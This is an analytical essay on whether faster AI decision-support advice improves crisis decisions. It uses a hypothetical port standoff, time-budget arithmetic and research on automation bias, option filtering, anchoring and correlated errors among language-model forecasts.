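# How faster AI advice affects the quality of crisis decisions

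## What faster advice changes in a crisis decision

AI decision-support systems are programs that analyse information or recommend actions and leave the choice to a person. Armed forces use them to find patterns in sensor data, propose targets, plan supplies and draft courses of action, which are alternative military plans for dealing with a problem. Much of their appeal is speed. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used one such program, the Maven Smart System, to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it had once taken (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). Researchers disagree about whether that speed leads to better decisions.

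Suppose a head of government learns at noon that a rival's warships will reach a disputed port at one o'clock. She can let them in, warn them off or open fire. Her staff would normally need 20 minutes to make a recommendation. This time, an AI program takes one minute to recommend firing warning shots, leaving her 59 minutes to decide instead of 40. How does she use the extra 19 minutes, and do they improve her decision?

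### What counts as a crisis decision

In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969), the American political scientist Charles Hermann defined a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, gives them little time to respond before the situation changes, and takes them by surprise. Later scholars started from this definition. Hermann expected people to decide in a substantially different way when all three conditions were present than when only one or two were.

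To show this, he drew threat, time and awareness as the three dimensions of a cube, so that changing one condition moves a case to a different corner. He called a case with high threat, surprise and plenty of time an innovative situation, in which a government can search widely for a response. His example is February 1947, when Britain unexpectedly told Washington that it would stop supporting Greece from April. The work that followed resulted in the Marshall Plan.

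Hermann calls a situation reflexive when officials anticipated the problem but have little time to respond. He cites Berlin in 1948. General Lucius Clay, the American commander there, had proposed an airlift by early April, and when Soviet forces began stopping traffic on 24 June, he called for one to start the next day. Hermann expected officials to decide even faster in such situations than in crises, because those who believe they have already considered a problem may respond almost by reflex. A recommendation that arrives in the first minute, like Clay's plan, gives officials a ready answer, but Washington had weeks to debate the airlift before it needed an answer.

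Later scholars dropped surprise as a condition for a crisis. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, a large database of crises, require a threat to basic values, an awareness of finite time for response, and a high probability of military hostilities. According to a footnote in *Crises in World Politics* (1982), Hermann himself had given up surprise as a necessary condition by 1980, in an article with Robert Mason. Surprise still seems to affect behaviour, however. Margaret Hermann and Dayton (2014), in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, looked at 81 cases and found that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived helped to shape how they decided.

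For the study of AI advice, a crisis decision can be defined as a choice that leaders or commanders make under high threat, limited time and serious uncertainty. This definition keeps the elements of threat and time but replaces surprise with uncertainty. The time available varies widely. Brecher and Wilkenfeld use the word "finite", and a finite crisis can last for weeks. Saving nineteen minutes on one recommendation matters a great deal to someone with half an hour to decide. It hardly matters over three weeks, though hundreds of such savings might.

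### The steps of a decision

An AI system speeds up some parts of a decision and barely touches others. The table divides the port example into seven steps.

| Step | At the port | Effect of an AI system on its length |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Radar tracks, intercepted messages, reports from the harbour | Shorter where the data already exist; no change if an ambassador has yet to call back |
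| Interpreting it | Working out whether the ships are an escort or an attack | Shorter |
| Generating options | Let them in, warn them, block them, fire | Much shorter |
| Recommending | "Fire warning shots" | Much shorter |
| Deliberating | Comparing options, testing assumptions, hearing objections | No automatic change |
| Deciding | The leader commits | No automatic change while a person holds the authority |
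| Carrying out | Orders go out and ships move | Planning may go faster; the ships do not |

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, illustrate how the early steps run together in practice with an example in which intelligence analysts ask a system to find and rank targets. The system combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by civilians nearby. It returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft or other platforms with suitable munitions. Then new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area. The new plan involves a larger blast and includes a new estimate of civilian harm. An officer,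 the authorizing commander and a military lawyer must now weigh the chance of losing the target against the added risk to civilians.

The system has completed four steps, and repeated some of them, probably in less time than a staff would need for one. The three people still have to do the weighing, and the system does not make that faster. But they work from a list it has already sorted, so they may never discuss a target that it ranked fortieth. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems structure the decision before the human enters it.

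The twenty minutes a human staff used to take were also useful. Staff members argue as they work, doubting reports and rejecting plans that would take too long, so the recommendation has already survived a few objections by the time it reaches the leader. Meanwhile, she may have telephoned an ally or formed a view of her own. When a program produces the recommendation in one minute, she has more time after it arrives but loses the debate and preparation that used to come before it.

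### Advice time, the deadline and deliberation

People who say that AI "speeds up decisions" often don't distinguish between three things. Advice time is the time between asking a question and receiving a recommendation. The outside deadline is when events remove the choice or change it into a different one. Deliberation is the time people spend comparing options, testing assumptions and hearing objections before they choose.

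The outside deadline in a crisis usually does not depend on how fast a staff works. Hermann recounts that in June 1950 American officials came to believe that North Korean forces would soon hold all of Korea unless the United States stepped in. President Truman first met his advisers about it on the evening of Sunday 25 June and committed ground troops early on Friday 30 June. The North Korean advance set that deadline, much as the Soviet missiles set one in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because they would soon be ready.

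The time leaders think they have can also differ from the time they actually have. Hermann cites evidence that decision makers perceived a larger difference in decision time between the Korean and Cuban crises than there actually was, with Korea seeming even shorter by comparison. Because people act on the deadline they perceive, a leader can rush even when hours remain.

The relation between the three is simple arithmetic. Call the time to the deadline *T*, the advice time *A* and the time needed to carry out the decision *E*. The longest possible deliberation after the advice arrives, *D*, is then

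*D* = *T* − *A* − *E*.

If orders at the port take ten minutes to have any effect, the leader with a human staff has at most 60 − 20 − 10 = 30 minutes to deliberate. With the program, she has at most 60 − 1 − 10 = 49. She may use all 49 minutes, deliberate for 30 and give the order 19 minutes early, or agree with the program after a glance at the screen. The equation assumes that *T* stays fixed, but *T* depends on what the people on the warships do.

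### How to judge a decision

Decision quality means how sound a choice was given what people could have known at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Researchers have three ways of assessing it, each with a weakness.

Judging the process means asking whether the deciders considered more than one option, and whether anyone tested the main assumption or argued against the favourite. These questions suit historical cases, where minutes and memoirs survive. But it is easy to mistake a long meeting for a careful one, and a group can do all this after its leader has made up her mind.

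Accuracy is a cleaner measure where a right answer exists. Kahn and colleagues asked cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the wing's taper, the wingtip's shape and the tail's shape. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an "algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their minds. The researchers scored reliance on the algorithm using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye. This is a fair test of whether people catch bad advice, but it is very different from the port case, where the choice to fire warning shots can't be scored as right or wrong.

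Everyone cares about outcomes, but the outcome of a single decision is a poor guide to how well it was made. Suppose that firing warning shots carries a 30% chance of starting a war and that letting the ships in carries a 5% chance. A leader who orders the shots without asking about either risk will still avoid war seven times in ten, and will probably get credit for firmness. A more careful leader who lets the ships in will still face war one time in twenty. The better process would show up in the results only over many similar decisions, and crises are too rare and too different from each other for that. It is also impossible to see what the rejected option would have led to.

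### Following and rejecting machine advice

Faster advice can improve a decision only if people use it well, and they can fail to do so in opposite directions.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The harm it can do depends on the task. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) contrasts a diner who trusts a calculator to split a restaurant bill with a military that trusts a missile-launch detection algorithm trained on too little data. Both have stopped looking for errors, and the military could respond to an attack that never happened.

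Automation bias produces errors of commission, where people act on a machine's wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine gave no prompt. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found both among 120 medical students prescribing for fictional patients. The students made errors of commission when the software raised a false alarm about a safe drug, leaving that drug out in 64% of cases, compared with 7% when they had no alerts. They made errors of omission when the software failed to flag a drug that was dangerous for the patient, missing the danger in 78% of cases, compared with 49% without alerts. In a crisis, an error of omission, such as not investigating a troop movement, may be harder to notice afterwards because it leaves no bad order behind.

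Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's advice when following it would give better results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their example, a driver leaves the usual route on a hunch, arrives twenty minutes late and thinks little of it. If the satellite navigation had made the same mistake, many drivers would stop trusting it. A commander who drops a generally reliable system after one bad call may be making the same error, or may be right because the call exposed a fault that will recur. An outside observer may not be able to tell which.

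The goal is calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. For example, a ship's navigator might accept the computer's route across open water but override it near a minefield missing from the computer's charts. Much of the research literature calls this appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. People can rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative, and a leader with ten minutes left to decide may be in that position.

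To measure calibration, researchers need to know what a person would have chosen without the advice, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) compares each person's first answer with the one they give afterwards. But someone who receives a recommendation within a minute may never have formed a first answer. A good overall score can also come from simply following the advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right 75% of the time, a richer display of its advice raised the share of cases that people handled correctly from 61.8% to 66.9%. They followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). The richer display made them more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same rates of following and overriding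 advice would have produced about 56% correct decisions with either display.

### Four views of the nineteen minutes

The most hopeful view is that the time saved goes into deliberation, so the leader at the port gets up to 49 minutes of argument instead of 30 and uses them to look for flaws in the case for warning shots. A more pessimistic view is that quick advice replaces judgment: the recommendation is hard to check under pressure, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn, and the order goes out at five past twelve. Other writers expect rivals to use up the time saved, since warships that also move on machine advice might arrive after 41 minutes and leave her with the same 30 as before. Horowitz lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the risks to strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power sees a reason to strike first. Finally, AI advice may slow decisions or change little,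 because the staff spend the nineteen minutes checking the program's work or because the leader sticks with her first opinion. People in the aircraft experiment stuck with theirs when they turned down correct advice in about 45% of the trials scored.

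## The case that faster advice leaves more time to think

In July 2021 the US military tested software that watches a rival's forces and raises an alert when their activity changes, so that an analyst can take a closer look by satellite. General Glen VanHerck, whose command ran the experiment, told reporters that "the ability to see days in advance creates decision space". He would use that space to move forces into position, offer the defense secretary or the president ways to deter the rival, and send messages, according to the transcript in *US Military Global Information Dominance Experiments*. He told Breaking Defense that these tools could help avoid a war as well as win one.

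Other American officials have promised faster and better decisions, which is slightly different from promising more time to think. A leader who uses the time AI saves to decide sooner can't also spend it thinking. *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023) reports that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said AI could speed up commanders' decisions and improve their quality and accuracy. She did not say that commanders would have longer to think. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command that oversees American nuclear forces, spoke of "better informed and more timely decisions" in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported him as saying that AI could give leaders more "decision space", but the phrase does not appear in the published speech.

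Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that software that recognises a missile launch faster could "buy back time" for the person who must respond. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished rapid, intuitive judgment (System 1) from slower, deliberate reasoning (System 2). Pressure pushes people towards intuition, and extra minutes might let them reason more deliberately. A leader who receives a false warning would then be less likely to order a hasty strike. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) similarly argues that AI in early-warning systems could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it can extend decision time. Horowitz presents his argument as one side of a debate that nobody yet has the evidence to settle.

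VanHerck, Horowitz and Chatham House all discuss earlier detection, which is not quite the same as faster advice. In the equation *D* = *T* − *A* − *E*, earlier detection increases *T*, because the leader learns of the problem sooner, whereas faster advice reduces *A*. At the disputed port, a system that detected the warships at eleven instead of noon would give the leader an extra hour, while one that advised her instantly would save at most the 20 minutes her staff would have taken. So the case for early warning may be sound even if faster recommendations help very little.

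### The argument in five premises

The argument for faster recommendations needs all of the following to be true:

1. Events set the deadline, and faster advice does not bring it forward.
2. Staff work uses up much of the time before the deadline.
3. An AI system can do that work faster and at least as well.
4. Leaders spend the time saved on deliberation.
5. More deliberation leads to a better choice.

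If the deadline stays the same and the AI system does the staff's work well, the leader gains the time the system saves. This extra time improves her decision only if she uses it to deliberate and deliberating helps.

These are all empirical claims, and each could be true in one crisis and false in another. If researchers judge a decision by the process behind it, the claim that deliberation helps becomes nearly true by definition, so they need to test it with another measure, such as accuracy.

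The assumption that faster advice won't change the deadline is plausible when the pressure comes from events already under way. In June 1950, for example, quicker memos from Truman's staff would not have made the North Korean army advance faster. The assumption is less plausible when the other side can see the response coming and adjust.

There is good evidence that staff work takes a lot of time. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how American forces plan a day of air strikes, a process that officially takes 72 hours. Commanders set objectives in the first 12. Staff then spend 24 hours developing and ranking targets and 30 hours matching them to weapons, aircraft and crews, though the two jobs partly overlap. Writing the orders takes another six hours, and they are ready 12 hours before the first mission. The staff therefore need 48 hours to turn the commanders'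 objectives into orders. Much of the work on the target list has involved copying information between spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters have struggled to keep their versions the same. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, one of the two authors repeatedly saw the delay frustrate General Tommy Franks, the American commander.

An air campaign is very different from a crisis in which a leader has an hour to decide, and the 48 hours include judgment as well as clerical work. Someone has to decide whether to destroy a building or put it out of use for a week, because that determines the choice of weapon. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco accept that AI cannot replace this kind of judgment, but they think it could assemble the information needed for it. The system they propose for air planning does not exist yet.

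Frank Kendall, as US Air Force secretary, predicted that AI would do more complicated things than people can, "much more accurately and much faster", according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. If so, AI would exceed the equal quality that this argument requires. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give a more concrete reason to think speed and accuracy could improve together. If every headquarters worked from the same data, nobody would plan a strike from an outdated target list, a mistake that can kill civilians or friendly troops. Trials such as the US Air Force's 2025 series, which Henley (2026) describes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, can test whether a machine's plans are as good as a staff's.

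The claim that leaders will spend the saved time thinking has the weakest support. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, came close to making it during the 2026 war with Iran. In a Bloomberg story that Jewish World Review reprinted, he said that AI did the initial screening of incoming data so that human analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. But analysts don't make the final choice. That same month, his commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, described a different goal, which was to make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", as DefenseScoop reported. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also want shorter air planning so that aircraft can reach new targets sooner. They do not suggest giving the saved hours to the commanders who set the objectives.

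### How the time could help

Supporters of AI advice suggest several ways it would help a leader who wants to use the extra time to think. Some of these don't depend on how many minutes it saves.

With faster AI advice, a commander could see more options before settling on one. Military staffs tend to consider fewer options when time runs short. A 2023 US Army handbook on planning notes that a commander with very little time can tell the staff to develop a single course of action, and that the choice then often rests on intuition. An AI program could take in the terrain, the weather, the forces on each side and the civilians nearby, then draft and rank several plans in the time a staff needs for one. The commander would treat the ranking as one more piece of evidence to weigh against her own experience.

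This version of the argument also applies beyond the battlefield, to the decision to go to war, which is the subject of *Computer says, “war”?* (2026). Senior commanders influence that decision because political leaders ask them what is militarily possible and how the enemy might respond. If the commanders bring three plans instead of one, the politicians can compare them rather than just accept a single plan or do nothing. In the port example, before the leader tells her cabinet that she favours warning shots, she might learn that she could let the ships in under escort.

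Fast advice also leaves more time for follow-up questions, which may be worth more than the first answer. The leader at the port has 50 minutes after setting aside ten for carrying out her orders. If her staff take 20 minutes per question and handle one at a time, she can ask two. With a program that answers in one minute, she could ask ten questions and still have 40 minutes left. She might ask what happens if the ships ignore the warning shots, then whether the answer changes if a storm is coming.

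In her statement to the US Senate, Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, suggests training a language model on Chinese leaders' writings and speeches, along with American intelligence reports about them. Analysts could then ask it how President Xi Jinping might act in particular circumstances. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, imagines American planners asking a similar model how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. In his example, the model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii.

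Planners who saw a 12% chance of nuclear retaliation would presumably want to ask about a different target, and they could do so immediately. Peters made up the figures to illustrate the idea, and he wants commanders to treat the model as only one input. But he also describes the situations it would cover as "largely unprecedented", so there are few past cases to check its percentages against. Planners could get many quick answers and learn a lot about how the model behaves without learning any more about China.

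Several programs could also test different assumptions at the same time. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay imagines one model mapping how a conflict could escalate while others estimate military effectiveness, the adversary's perceptions and ways to end the fighting. He compares this to a national security staff, which already combines different kinds of expertise, but he expects the models to examine millions of scenarios where people manage a handful. At the port, one program could work out what follows if the warships are only escorting a merchant vessel, and another what follows if the harbour radar is wrong. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, is developing a related tool that reads analysts' draft reports, suggests evidence they have missed and points out weak reasoning.

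Keay simulates future conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, running each simulation hundreds of times under varying conditions. Most of this work would take place long before a crisis, so leaders might begin one with a better understanding of how it could go wrong. But they might also deliberate less, if Hermann was right that officials who think they have already considered a problem respond almost by reflex.

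Another benefit would be less tiredness. The Army handbook warns that the longer an operation lasts, the more commanders leave important pieces out of their guidance, because they are short of sleep and time. Reporters described President George W. Bush's advisers as puffy-eyed from lack of sleep when they met on 12 September 2001. If software takes over the sorting and drafting, a leader might come to the decision fresher. A wearable sensor could also alert her when exhaustion is likely to be affecting her, if she is willing to share her heart rate and sleep data. Both would help her use the available time better, even without lengthening it. The benefit would be greater in a crisis that lasts for days.

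Finally, AI might help people stay calm. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, the political scientists Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler think that in a nuclear confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis, AI could offer an unemotional perspective and help leaders work out an adversary's motives. A frightened government may mistake a rival's defensive move for preparation for an attack, and a system that lists other explanations could make it slower to reach that conclusion. Holmes and Wheeler still want people to keep control, partly because a machine cannot experience the fear or trust that influences human decisions.

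### What checking costs

Every option that a system produces takes time to check. A simple time budget, with illustrative figures, shows how quickly this checking can use up the time saved by faster advice.

The program at the port saves 19 minutes. Suppose that it returns *n* options and that the leader needs *c* minutes to check each of them. Her net gain, *G*, is

*G* = 19 − *nc*.

With her human staff, she would have had 30 minutes to deliberate if she spent two minutes on each option.

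| Options returned | Minutes spent checking | Net gain in minutes | Minutes left to deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 17 | 47 |
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 43 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 39 |
| 9 | 18 | 1 | 31 |
| 10 | 20 | −1 | 29 |

With three options to check, she is 13 minutes better off than if she had waited for her staff, but with ten she is a minute worse off. If the options are harder to check, fewer of them will use up the time she saved. At five minutes each, four options put her a minute behind.

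The budget slightly understates the program's advantage. It assumes that the leader accepts her staff's recommendation without checking it, because they have already argued it through. If she would have spent two minutes checking it, the program's advantage grows by two minutes, and she is one minute ahead even with ten options to check. She could also divide the options among four advisers, who could check all ten in six minutes if none of them took more than three options, though they would then need time to report back to her.

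Some checking is also part of deliberation. An adviser who discovers that the plan to block the harbour depends on patrol boats two hours away has tested an assumption, which is what the extra time was for. Confirming that the program has read the map correctly does take time away from deliberation, but a human staff would have spent most of that time before the recommendation arrived.

If the leader skips the checks, *c* is zero and she has the full 19 minutes to think, but nobody has examined the recommendation. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported that presenters at a workshop on AI and nuclear command worried less about AI outputs that people could validate without time pressure than about outputs that people could not validate and that were meant to support a rapid decision. The argument that faster advice leaves more time to think is therefore more plausible for crises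 that last days or weeks than for the shortest ones, where leaders would value an extra minute most and have the strongest reason to skip the checks.

### Whether the system should choose what to show

To deal with too many options, supporters suggest that the system rank all ten and show the leader the best three, so that she keeps her 13 minutes.

But she also never sees the other seven. Suppose that the option she would have judged best appears in the system's top three in four crises out of five. In the fifth, she will spend her extra 13 minutes comparing three plans that don't include it, and thinking longer about them won't help her find it. The problem grows as the system becomes more powerful. If Keay's models examined a million scenarios and showed her three, she would see 0.0003% of their work and would have to trust the software about the rest.

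Human staffs also filter options, often more severely. A staff that follows the Army's advice for very short deadlines brings the commander one plan, so a program that shows three leaves out less. The leader can ask a colonel what he left out and why, and she may know from experience that he dislikes naval plans. She could ask the program the same question, but reconsidering each rejected option takes another two minutes, and she may not know what the program tends to undervalue.

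Someone also has to write the rule for ranking the options before the crisis begins. If the program at the port ranks them by how quickly they would stop the ships, warning shots may come first and letting the ships in will come last. If it ranks them by the risk of war, the order could reverse. Annett (2026) argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that military competition increasingly centres on control over the "decision-space itself". Inside a government, some of that control would pass to whoever chose the ranking rule, perhaps years earlier and with a different crisis in mind.

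## The case that faster advice replaces judgment

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Toni Erskine and Steven Miller, who study how AI could influence decisions to go to war, think such promises protect less than they seem to. In *Computer says, “war”?*, they warn that a leader could keep the formal power to decide but do little more than endorse outputs she can neither understand nor check. Kahn (2025) likewise argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that merely putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security.

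At the port, the leader would still order the warning shots at five past twelve. But if she would order whatever appeared on the screen, the time she had left to decide would make no difference. Critics who expect this think ordinary habits of mind and office incentives would be enough to cause it, even if she is diligent and the program is usually right.

### Why people accept the first answer

People's judgments tend to stay close to whatever figure or proposal they see first, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If the leader first reads "fire warning shots", she may spend her time on how many shots to fire and how close to the ships, and never ask whether to fire at all.

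*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured anchoring among pathology experts, who made one assessment on their own and another with an AI system's output. In the second assessment, they gave the output almost as much weight as their own first judgment, whether this made them more accurate or less. This anchoring seemed to grow under time pressure.

A fluent answer can also make people overconfident. Erskine and Miller point out that language models produce text by statistical inference, but that the result can look as if someone had reasoned about the problem. A leader who is used to reading staff papers may trust an AI recommendation in the same format as much as one that a staff had argued over for 20 minutes.

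A leader who receives AI advice may also become less willing to admit that she doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people who received AI advice were less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for being accurate. Being paid for accuracy made them more likely to overrule the advice, so high stakes may help, but they were still less willing to withhold judgment than people who had no advice. In a crisis, "I don't know" is often a useful answer because it prompts someone to ask the rival's ambassador what the ships are doing.

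In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine worries about the same loss of doubt in decisions to start a war. A government that claims war is its last resort has to compare several possible futures. She argues that AI systems could bring "unwarranted certainty and singularity" to that comparison and make a war look more permissible than it is.

Even a leader with doubts may find it easier to accept the advice than to question it. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, gives the example of a targeting screen where questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one. Talbert expects approval to become the default on such a screen. Officers may also accept advice to protect their careers. According to *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026),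 an officer who overrides a system and turns out to be wrong can expect personal blame, while one who follows bad advice can blame the AI.

People most need to check AI advice when a mistake would be catastrophic. A nuclear missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and even a warning system with an excellent record could still raise a false alarm. Amoroso and colleagues argue that people would therefore have to verify every alarm, which could take at least as much time as the software saved.

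### Options that never appear

Talbert worries most about what he calls the triage trap, in which software decides which options reach a commander before she has weighed anything. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which she sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. In the triage trap she sees one target, and her only task is to approve it.

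Suppose the best choice at the port is to let the ships in under escort. If that option is third on the leader's list and she orders warning shots because the program ranked them first, she has misjudged a listed option, and an adviser could still point it out. If the escort option is missing, she could distrust the program, compare the listed options perfectly and still choose badly. She would have to think of the escort herself, and a ready-made list discourages that kind of independent thought.

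The gap is also hard to notice, because a list of three good options doesn't feel incomplete. Amoroso and colleagues cite Kahneman's "what you see is all there is" finding, that people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and treat missing information as if it did not exist.

The two problems need different remedies. Training people to be more sceptical could reduce automation bias, but it doesn't make a system show options it has left out. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show alternatives and competing explanations, even if this takes more time.

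Talbert's own example comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team used AI to watch a hotel's cameras for members of the other team. One of them left by a side exit, wearing a simple disguise and keeping his head down, and the system ranked that camera's footage below footage with more confident matches. Data from another sensor later suggested that he had gone, and an analyst rewound the recording and recognised him by his uneven walk. Nothing had malfunctioned. The team recovered because it had a second source of information and had kept the footage. A leader who receives only a finished list may have neither. Talbert offers the story as an illustration, and it doesn't show how often systems hide something important.

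### Vigilance and skill

The better a system performs, the less reason people have to check it. Talbert considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis add that an organisation can make trust in a system part of its rules, for example by cutting the time it allows for checks until people see them as redundant.

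Officers can become less vigilant and still let fewer errors through if the program improves enough. Suppose a program gives wrong advice in 10 cases out of 100 and an alert officer catches half of the errors, so five get through. If the program improves until it is wrong only once in 100 cases, the officer could stop checking altogether and only one error would get through. But the program's record comes from routine cases. If it is wrong 20 times in 100 in crises, an officer who has stopped checking would let all 20 errors through, including the ten that an alert officer would have caught. This is a serious worry because crises are rare and unlike one another, and machine-learning systems rely on past data to interpret the present.

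Erskine and Miller also fear that people who rely on machine advice will lose the ability to do without it. Neil Renic, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, extends this concern to moral judgment. He argues that fast, falsely confident advice dulls leaders' sense of the tragedy of violence and makes them more likely to use force unwisely. Osonde Osoba, who worked on the same research project, replies that people lose one skill as they specialise in another. An officer who no longer compiles target lists might become better at judging them.

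Kahn gives a case in which handing over a task is clearly right. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the US Navy tells the pilot to keep his hands off the control stick and watch, because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The Navy can test that rule over many similar launches, but no government can practise starting wars in the same way. A government would therefore have much weaker grounds for telling a leader to leave the decision to an AI. The fears about skill are still predictions, though, and Erskine and Miller acknowledge that their account of AI in decisions to go to war is speculative.

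### Johnson's three risks

*GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, by James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, applies the argument to nuclear crises. Planners have long written scenarios to prepare for surprises, without claiming that any of them would happen, while forecasters estimate how likely an event is. Johnson thinks generative AI blurs the line between scenarios and forecasts. A program can simulate an adversary's intentions, show missiles crossing a map and attach a percentage, and leaders may then treat a possibility as a prediction. He sees three risks in this.

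One risk is that unlikely paths to nuclear war come to seem normal. If a model often simulates a Chinese nuclear response to American naval activity in the Taiwan Strait, planners may get used to the idea and start building plans around it. Johnson thinks language models are prone to produce such scenarios because they learn from writing about war, and far more of that writing is about escalation than about crises that ended quietly.

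Leaders may also become falsely certain about an adversary's intentions. When Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar in 2025, it designed the strike to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognised this as restraint. Johnson suggests that an AI system might have classified it as aggression. Machines could also fail to recognise a warning. Erskine and Miller mention a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which an autonomous underwater vehicle cannot interpret a warning shot, which contributes to the outbreak of a war. The leader at the port might therefore want to know whether people are steering the ships, since an autonomous ship might not understand a warning.

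Finally, a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. In a story Johnson sets in 2028, an American system estimates an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. An intelligence officer suggests that China may only be holding a drill, but the admiral raises the alert level and disperses his aircraft. In response to these moves, a Chinese system estimates a 91% chance of an American strike, and China mobilises its missile brigades. The American system then raises its estimate to 95%. Each side treats the other's reaction to its own moves as new evidence of hostile intent.

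This is a plausible way for a crisis to get out of hand, but the story can't show how likely it is. Johnson wrote his scenarios with the help of ChatGPT and other language models, partly to examine how they portray crises. He also draws on simulations in which language models escalated conflicts, research on automation bias and the history of intelligence failures. None of this includes a real nuclear crisis in which an AI forecast misled leaders. He also cites contrary evidence from a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, in which analytic tools reportedly helped to clarify activity at Pakistani military bases and made it less likely that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

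Johnson himself says these dangers are not inevitable. In *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026), he argues that how a leader thinks matters as much as how the system works. Leaders who think in probabilities and change their minds easily would handle the same advice differently from those committed to one doctrine.

### When advisers and agencies agree

Leaders rarely decide alone, but the advisers who could catch what they miss may hesitate to contradict a system that their superiors trust. Amoroso and colleagues expect subordinates to copy senior officers' lenient attitude towards machine advice, especially if those officers reward them for it. Once the leader at the port has agreed with the recommendation, a defence minister who disagrees has to argue against both her and the program.

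Erskine and Miller expect a different problem, that leaders will receive conflicting advice from machines. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them protective of their own roles, and each could develop its own system. A president might then have to choose among several AI assessments during a crisis. This would be confusing, but the president would at least see that the systems disagreed.

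It may be more dangerous if the agencies agree because their systems share faults. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasters make errors of the same typical size that average out to zero, and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, then averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging those of *N* fully independent forecasters, where

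*N* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

*N* is about 1.2 for three models with a correlation of 0.77, and about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2. A leader who hears the same forecast from three agencies using these models may think she has three independent opinions when she has little more than one.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

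### Whether speed itself does the harm

Much of this case is an argument against bad or badly presented advice at any speed. To show that speed does harm, critics would need to compare two leaders who receive the same recommendation, one after one minute and the other after 20. The table gives the likely difference for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | If the same advice took 20 minutes |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Weaker, if the leader formed her own view while waiting |
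| Fluent wording | No obvious change |
| Effort of checking | No change, though she would have less time for it |
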